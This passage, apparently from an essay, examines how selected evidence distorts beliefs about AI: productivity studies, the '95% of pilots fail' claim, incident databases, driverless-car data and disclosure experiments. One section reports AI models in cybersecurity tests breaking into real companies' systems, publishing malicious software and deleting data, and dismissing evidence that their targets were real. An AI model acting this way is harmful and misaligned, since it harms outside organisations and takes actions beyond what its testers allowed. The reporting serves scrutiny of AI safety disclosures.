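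Researchers with good access to a company can face another filter, because the company may control what they publish. METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

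METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. Redacting for that reason would not obviously hide more good results than bad ones, or the reverse, and METR had seen the evidence before it reached its conclusions. But readers cannot check how much the hidden evidence supports the estimate, so they must rely largely on METR's judgement.

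### More code, but few more releases

A study can include the right people and tasks and still mislead through its choice of outcome. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at several stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that complete a task unsupervised.

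| Outcome | Level after adopting AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully report a seventeenfold increase in code or a 30% increase in releases from the same tools. The code figure would make a far better customer story, although the release figure is closer to what customers get. AI raised all six measures, so the company wouldn't need luck to find a flattering one.

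The study is usually summarized as finding that coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves, so only the 180% figure includes them. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% but still leaves a very large gap.

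Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks: people still have to review code, test it and decide what to release, and writing code faster does little to speed up that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. The elasticity would be zero if the two were useful only in fixed proportions, and high if more of either could easily make up for less of the other. At 0.25, extra code adds little value unless people also have time to handle it.

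Demirer and colleagues did not have random assignment, so they had to account for selection among the people who adopt AI. A developer may sign up for a coding tool just before starting a big project, and would then have written more code anyway. They therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The earlier date matters because many developers who now seem not to use AI do use it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

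The researchers also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the researchers cannot separate these explanations with their data. The study also omits software that companies write for their own use, so a firm could benefit a good deal from AI without releasing anything that Demirer and colleagues would count.

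Experiments with developers seem to disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company-run experiments with 4,867 developers and finds that an autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Becker and colleagues object to such measures because AI can lead developers to split the same work into more tasks, which raises the count without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI. The participants also differed. Less experienced developers gained more in the company experiments, and METR had recruited highly experienced ones, so both results could be correct.

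The same difficulty affects what AI companies publish about themselves. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The GitHub data are a reason for doubt, since lines of code there rose more than four times as much as the number of files changed. Merged code is still a better measure than code merely written, because it has at least been accepted into the company's software.

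### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Selection and loose definitions can also exaggerate failure rates. The most famous example comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

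The 5% in the report refers to AI tools built for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. According to the report, 60% of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The remaining 95% include the 40% that had never investigated one and another 40% that had investigated one but not piloted it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, which is still a poor result, but the failure rate is 75% rather than 95%. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, the successful 5% were only two or three of them.

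The standard for success was also high and rather vague. Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profits. A tool that people used every day with modest benefits could fall short. In the report's appendix, they define success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and report measuring returns six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems, which would make the success rate too low.

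General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better. About 50% of organisations had piloted them and 40% had implemented them, so roughly four in five pilots led to use. Staff at more than 90% of the companies also used personal AI accounts for work, and the results of official projects would not include that benefit. Even among tailored tools, the failure rate is uncertain. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) elsewhere reports that about 67% of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33% of tools built internally. Any mix of the two would have a success rate of at least 33%, so these figures must be based on a more lenient definition of success than the 5% figure, or on a different set of projects.

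Some of the confusion comes from the report itself. Its summary says that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" and, two sentences later, that 5% of pilots are extracting millions in value. The first statement counts organisations and the second counts pilots, and neither follows from the figures on implementation. On 18 August 2025, Fortune (2025) used a third standard of success, reporting that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue acceleration, under a headline about 95% of pilots failing. The article also cited 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, neither of which matches the report. A day later, another Fortune article said that 95% of organisations reported no effect on profits from their formal AI investments.

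Another Fortune article reported that the claim had alarmed investors within three days, and noted that NANDA might benefit if people thought existing AI tools were inadequate. The report attributes failures to tools that do not learn or adapt, and presents NANDA's technology as part of the remedy. There is no sign that the researchers distorted their results to benefit NANDA.

The sample could be biased in either direction. Companies announce projects they are proud of, so the 300 public initiatives probably look better than average. But people who agree to an interview about the difficulties of AI may have had more of them than most. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which way willingness to participate biased their sample, and they call the implementation figures only "directionally accurate". The report is reasonable evidence that many firms in early 2025 struggled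 to turn tailored AI tools into visible gains, but it does not support a failure rate of 95%.

### What executives report and what their figures imply

Surveys that do not recruit people to talk about AI projects report more modest effects. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, revised in March 2026, covers nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* reports that more than 90% of firms had seen no measurable effect on employment, and most had not yet seen a measurable improvement in productivity.

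The 90% figure counts something different from the 95% of pilots said to fail, so it does not confirm that claim. The 90% includes firms whose AI tools help staff without changing the size of the workforce, and many firms were not trying to cut jobs. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked executives why they invested in AI, and higher productivity ranked above lower labour costs.

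Baslandze and colleagues, including economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University, surveyed more than 700 financial executives. Most belonged to a panel that answers quarterly questions about business conditions, so they had not joined because of their experience with AI. That makes the sample better than one gathered at conferences, but about a fifth of the responses came from supplementary surveys, some of them sent to Duke alumni in finance and technology.

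The executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. Most firms could have seen no gain, since a 9% gain at one firm in five would produce that average. The average is also far below the gains in most experiments with developers, as one would expect, because it covers whole companies and much of their work involves little AI. In a revised version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption at most firms as shallow and consisting mainly of subscriptions.

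The survey also allowed a check on the reported gain of 1.8%. Executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees, and the researchers combined the two answers into an implied gain in revenue per worker. A 1% rise in revenue and a 0.4% reduction in staff, for instance, would imply a gain of about 1.4%. The average implied gain for 2025 was about 0.6%, a third of the reported gain, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

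Both numbers in this comparison are estimates by the same executives, and nobody audited the revenue figures. The comparison is therefore not a test of executives' beliefs against their accounts, though it is sometimes taken as one. The gap shows that their answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong. They may have overestimated the productivity gain, as the developers in METR's study did, or underestimated how much AI contributed to sales, which is hard to isolate when prices, advertising and the economy are also changing.

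Baslandze and colleagues favour a third explanation, that better work takes time to bring in revenue and that some improvements in quality never show up in sales. Economists noticed a similar delay with computers in the 1980s. The executives expected the implied gain to reach about 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they had reported for 2025. A one-year delay would produce roughly this pattern. The 2026 figure is only a forecast, but if the delay is real, the revenue they attribute to AI when they look back on 2026 should show it.

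## Incident reports and developers' safety disclosures

Incident databases have the opposite bias to customer stories, because they collect only failures. Volunteers and researchers maintain these public lists of cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, depend heavily on the press. Typically, someone submits a news article about a failure, and an editor decides whether to include it.

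### How a failure gets into a database

Before a failure can appear in one of these databases, someone has to notice it, work out that software caused it and tell a journalist, who has to think it worth an article. This can happen within hours when a chatbot swears at a customer, because the customer has a screenshot. The hospital's letter-drafting software might leave a changed dose out of a reply to a patient. The hospital would find out only if the patient rang up, and a nurse would then correct the mistake without anyone outside the hospital hearing about it.

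Suppose that AI systems make 100,000 small errors and ten dramatic ones in a year, and that journalists report half of the dramatic errors but only one in 50,000 of the small ones. The database will gain five dramatic cases and two small ones. A reader will conclude that AI usually fails dramatically, even though small errors are 10,000 times as common.

One entry in an incident database can also cover any number of errors. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A database might give MIDAS one entry, just as it might for one rude reply from a chatbot.

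Trends in the number of entries are just as hard to interpret. If entries double in a year while the use of AI triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third. The count can also rise because more journalists are covering AI or because the database has more volunteers.

### What 283 failures can show

Raji and colleagues started from an AIAAIC list of over 800 cases, which journalism professionals helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI, machine learning or "data-driven" and the reported harm came from its failure. They tagged each case with a cause, regrouping the tags as they went.

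Some systems were built for a task that no software could do, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had design or construction faults, including missing safety features. Others failed after deployment, under conditions or attacks their developers had not prepared for. With the rest, the problem was that someone had falsified or overstated what the system could do.

This classification is useful because the causes call for different remedies. More testing can catch a coding mistake, but it can't make it possible to tell from a face whether someone has a criminal record. The selection of cases weakens the classification only a little, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists. But types that rarely reach the press could be missing. The cases also predate the wide use of chatbots, so the mix of causes has probably changed.

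The 283 cases cannot show how often AI fails. They make up about 35% of the list, but that is the share of listed cases that met the researchers' criteria, not the share of AI systems, or even of harmful ones, that malfunction. Raji and colleagues go beyond their data when they describe "a market saturated with dysfunctional, deployed AI products". They may be right, but a list of failures could look much the same whether 1% of products fail or half of them do. One of their examples, a facial recognition pilot by New York's transport authority, had a reported error rate of 100%, but that does not show how many other pilots did better.

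### Driverless cars and their mileage

Driverless cars show how much more useful incident reports are with a denominator. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, whether or not a journalist notices them. This removes the biggest source of selection in incident databases.

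The regulator's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. A company that reported 40 crashes over 20 million miles would have a fifth of the crash rate of one that reported 10 crashes over one million miles, but without the mileage it would look four times as dangerous.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. Although the comparison is Waymo's own, outsiders can check the company's crashes against the reports it had to file.

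Most of the dispute is about the human benchmark. The road safety regulator estimates that police do not record about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone. Driverless car companies have to report many minor collisions that ordinary drivers would settle between themselves, so comparing raw counts is biased against driverless cars. Waymo's researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction is uncertain, but it has little effect when the gap is so large. Without it, a 92% reduction would shrink to about 88%.

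Deciding which humans to compare the cars with is harder. The average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in cars without modern safety features. Beating that average does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The comparison also covers city streets in places with little snow, so it provides little evidence about safety on icy roads or motorways.

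Even 56.7 million miles are too few to estimate a death rate reliably. American traffic has about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance. A company could therefore have no deaths, or one fatal crash, and readers would still know little about its true death rate. Injuries are common enough to measure, so the evidence about them is much stronger.

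### Which incidents companies must report

Most AI systems have no mandatory reporting scheme like the one for driverless cars and no published count of how often people use them. These are the main reporting duties for medical devices and general AI models as of December 2026.

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary | Yes |
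| EU Medical Device Regulation | Serious incidents | 15 days, sooner for deaths and public health threats | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | No, starts in January 2027 |

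The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but that duty depends on rules the EU has moved to postpone.

These laws would leave most cases of unreliable AI unreported even if every company complied. California defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The EU's definition is wider and includes serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. If an assistant gave thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice, the error would rarely meet either definition. The reports also don't go straight to the public. California keeps them confidential and will publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027.

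Medicine has the longest experience with duties to report incidents, and that experience is discouraging. In 1986, Congress's audit agency found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem the more serious it was. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the 1% figure is out of date. But the FDA still warns that its database cannot be used to determine how often devices fail, because problems are under-reported and the database doesn't include the number of devices in use.

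An AI error may be even easier to miss than a broken pump. When a prediction model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the patient's decline looks like the ordinary course of the illness, so a doctor has no obvious reason to file a report. The Michigan researchers compared the scores from Epic's first model with patients' records to find the cases it had missed, rather than collecting complaints.

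### What Microsoft did not publish about Bing Chat

The developer of an AI system often knows more about its failures than anyone else, but usually decides for itself what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour.

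Microsoft did explain at the time that very long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited their length. Users then knew how to avoid the problem, but other developers learned little about whether their own models might behave the same way. The public learned of Bing Chat's failures only because they appeared on users' screens. If the model had made equally serious mistakes inside a company's private systems and Microsoft had said nothing, journalists and database editors would have had nothing to find.

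Casper and colleagues argue that governments should make companies produce more evidence before demanding strong evidence of harm. They also warn against reading too much into a clean record, noting that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. At 95% confidence, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. An absence of published AI incidents is even weaker evidence of reliability, because companies can keep AI failures private, whereas the shuttle explosion was public.

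### The break-ins Anthropic found in its records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start searching its own records on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by the next day staff had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

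All three incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

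Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They could not have told a journalist about it, so a database that relied on the press would have missed these incidents until Anthropic disclosed them. The disclosure also depended on luck, since Anthropic might have searched much later if OpenAI had said nothing.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, which ran the developer experiments. Anthropic then widened its search from 141,006 test runs to about 481 million records of many kinds. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but a method that catches only half of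 such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The apparent rate depends heavily on the denominator. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 runs in the original search. Adding the fourth incident and dividing by 481 million records gives one in 69 million, but many of those records had nothing to do with hacking. The better denominator would be the number of cybersecurity tests accidentally connected to the internet, since only those could have gone wrong in this way.

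More cases from other developers followed. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* appeared in August, and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* appeared in September. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute's testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

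Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise the ones that search hardest. Suppose two companies each have five incidents. One searches its records well and reports four, while the other never looks and reports none. The second company's models will appear safer only because it did not look.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

The September account corrected the July one in several ways, mostly to Anthropic's disadvantage.

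| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four |
| Earliest | April | January |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour | Two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness |
| What Claude Opus 4.7 did to its target | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
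| Why the internal research model stopped | It realised that its target was real | It did realise this, but stopping may have been lucky |

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, basing this largely on what Claude had written in its reasoning. After more thorough tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a good reason to publish a provisional explanation, but a company writing in a hurry about its own product is more likely to settle on an innocent explanation.

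The internal research model shows how a single case can mislead even people who have all the records. It was the newest of the three models, and it stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic warned in July against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, but still saw the model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism". Researchers later restarted the model from various points in the same run, and it carried on attacking in most of these reruns, so the original result was unusually good.

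Anthropic had already given politicians its first explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later walked back that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled this better.

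Anthropic also disclosed that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since built a simulated exercise with similar features, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The drop is encouraging, but neither figure estimates how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke the behaviour. Before doing anything harmful, the newer models also said, correctly this time, that the exercise was a simulation.

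### METR's review of the risk report

A developer can also publish a general assessment of its models' dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe, for instance through misalignment when they work in high-stakes settings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also discovered a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

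Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other embarrassing admissions from Anthropic's risk report, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. These admissions make Anthropic's report more credible than a customer story, but they do not show that the company disclosed everything important.

METR was able to compare Anthropic's public risk report with a fuller internal version, and it gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"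 and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the reason for the low risk rating, and that reason matters as much as the rating. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

Some of the examples Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, since details of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone exploit it. But the public report still gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, which they had no way to correct.

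For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. It is a good sign that Anthropic allowed such criticism to be published. Still, a right of veto creates the same problem as an unpublished trial, because readers cannot count the reviews that a company has blocked.

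Anthropic has since given METR much more access, as *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October. It has separately agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins and question Anthropic employees. METR's next publications showed that giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily give everyone else more evidence.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

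According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the public wording still gave readers an upper limit that the company was not sure of.

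METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted its work and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that something is missing. METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

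## How readers respond to selected evidence

A customer story should raise a careful reader's confidence only a little. Suppose the hospital manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the letter-drafting software would satisfy 80% of hospitals, and a 60% chance that it would satisfy only 20%. Then she finds a success story on the vendor's website. If the software would satisfy 80% of hospitals, the chance that such a story would exist is perhaps 90%. If it would satisfy only 20%, the chance is still 60%, because the vendor needs only one happy customer who is willing to be named. Multiplying each figure by her starting probability gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The two possibilities are now equally likely, so she should raise her estimate from 40% to 50%.

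The reader's estimate would be much higher if she assumed the vendor had picked a hospital at random. A random hospital would have a 0.8 probability of being satisfied if the software works widely and a 0.2 probability if it doesn't. Her estimate would then be 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. The extra 23 points come from selection neglect.

With the same numbers, a careful reader who finds no customer story on a vendor's website should also lower her estimate, from 40% to 14%, because a vendor whose software worked widely would probably have found a customer to feature. A reader who neglects selection stays at 40%. Over many such products, the second reader's estimates would average 64%, while the careful reader's would average 40%, the actual share of products that work widely.

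### Silence as bad news

Economists have argued that buyers should be very suspicious when a vendor publishes no results. VoxEU traces the idea to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981. Suppose five vendors have found in tests that their tools are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% accurate. If they all stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 70%, so the two vendors above that figure will publish. Buyers will then expect a silent vendor's tool to be about 60% accurate, which gives the vendor at 70% a reason to publish too. The average of the remaining two is 55%, so the vendor at 60% will also publish. Only the worst vendor gains nothing by publishing, and buyers can work out its tool's accuracy from its silence.

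The argument holds only if vendors know how accurate their tools are, buyers know that vendors know, publishing is cheap and nobody can lie. AI vendors often don't meet the first condition, since many teams never formally measure accuracy, so a vendor may publish nothing because it has no measurements. Vendors can also publish one flattering result and omit the rest, as Workado did. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart of one model's lower lifetime costs. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder what other charts the salesman could have shown.

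The argument also assumes that buyers are suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender learned a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If everyone had reasoned as the economists predicted, senders would have revealed every number except perhaps the lowest, and receivers would have taken silence to mean the lowest.

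Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. The senders' stated expectations of these guesses were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. A marketing department that leaves out its worst results may predict its customers' reactions equally well.

Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. In their earlier summary for VoxEU, the researchers reported that telling receivers how often senders had revealed each number also helped. Software buyers rarely get either kind of information. A hospital might choose a system only once in several years, and it never finds out how well the products it rejected would have worked.

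### Bets on graduates and dropouts

Warning people that examples are hand-picked does not stop the examples from influencing them. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, using "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than a billion dollars. They chose five unicorns, such as Spotify, that each had one founder who graduated from college and another who dropped out. They randomly assigned participants to see the five companies with their graduate founders, the same companies with their dropout founders, or no examples.

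Participants who saw examples had to answer questions confirming they understood that the selection was biased and that examples on the other side existed. Everyone then bet on either an unnamed graduate founder or an unnamed dropout, with a $1 bonus if the chosen founder's company became a unicorn. The researchers told participants that these founders would come from a representative database. They excluded anyone who failed the checks, which left 1,317 of the 1,650 recruits.

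| Examples shown | Share who bet on the graduate |
|---|---|
| Successful graduates | 87% |
| None | 47% |
| Successful dropouts | 32% |

The choice of examples moved the bets by 55 percentage points among people who had just acknowledged that the examples were biased. About four in five participants who saw examples were at least fairly confident in their bets. Many also gave reasons that the researchers had not suggested, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

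The real money was a weak incentive. The researchers gave each founder a 1 in 500 chance of success, so either bet was worth about a fifth of a cent. A choice between two options can also exaggerate a small change of mind, but the groups differed widely in confidence too. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 for people who saw graduates and −21 for those who saw dropouts. Each group had also read that "some people believe" its kind of founder does better, which may have added to the effect.

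Lifchits and colleagues tested what people think successful companies have in common, not how often they think companies succeed, so their result applies most directly to the lessons readers take from AI case studies. A manager who reads about five hospitals that stopped having a nurse check the software's letters may decide that dropping the check helps, even if she knows that the vendor chose those hospitals.

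### How many people correct for what is missing

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) measured how far people misjudge an average when they see only some of the data. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore infer that every hidden number was below 100, and so 70 on average.

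In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The best estimate was 110, the average if each hidden number is counted as 70. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120, halfway between those estimates. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median answer was 110.

Enke scored the answers from 0 (full correction for the hidden numbers) to 1 (no correction) and found that selection raised the typical score by 0.4 to 0.6. In three versions of the experiment with selected numbers, about 74 of 224 participants came close to full correction, while 51 ignored the hidden numbers entirely. Most of the others were inconsistent from one round to the next.

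Many of Enke's participants seem never to have thought about the hidden numbers while making their estimates. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% answered correctly when asked directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Feedback after each round had no visible effect, unlike in the game with senders and receivers.

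In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) put people in a position more like a software buyer's. Participants decided whether to invest in projects and could consult a record of how other people's projects had turned out, but the record covered only projects that someone had invested in. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and each investor saw one of the dice before deciding. Investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 29%.

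The record misled people because the earlier investors had looked at different dice. Suppose they invested whenever their own die showed at least 6. For a newcomer whose die shows a 6, the true chance of success is 15%. But in the record, 30% of the projects with a 6 on that die would have succeeded, because the earlier investors had avoided many projects with low numbers on the other dice. Anyone who trusted the record would invest and, on average, lose money.

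Barron and colleagues ran an investment game with 192 participants in a Berlin laboratory. The best policy was to invest only on a 9 or a 10, which is 20% of the possible rolls. By the last five rounds, participants who could see the outcome of every project, backed or not, were investing on 28% of rolls, while those who saw only the backed projects invested on 36%. In another group, the researchers replaced one investor with a computer that had the results of all three dice and backed only winners, and the human participants invested on 42%.

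The computer's effect suggests that the better early adopters are at judging where an AI tool will work, the more their results will mislead organisations that are worse at judging it. But the bias disappeared in a version where all the investors saw the same die. A hospital that chooses software by the same criteria as the hospitals in the case studies therefore has less bias to correct for, if it can find out what those criteria were.

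A second experiment, conducted online, showed how many people made the correction. Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with the same person's choices in two sets of lotteries, one with the true odds of success and one with the inflated odds from the record. Of the 202 participants in the main version, 3% invested exactly as they did with the true odds and 47% exactly as they did with the inflated odds. About 80% were at least partly misled. People without any record also invested too often in this version, so the record does not explain all of the participants' mistakes. But results were similar in another version that had less of this problem, where 6% corrected fully and 79% were at least partly misled.

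With three dice, hints and extra information about the missing projects did not help, but using only two dice reduced the neglect. This may explain why Enke's hint worked better. People in Enke's experiment could easily correct for the hidden numbers once they remembered them. With three dice, they could know that projects were missing and still have no idea how much that mattered. A software buyer faces this harder problem, because the right correction depends on how much more likely a success is to be published than a failure, which she isn't told.

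### From the laboratory to AI buyers

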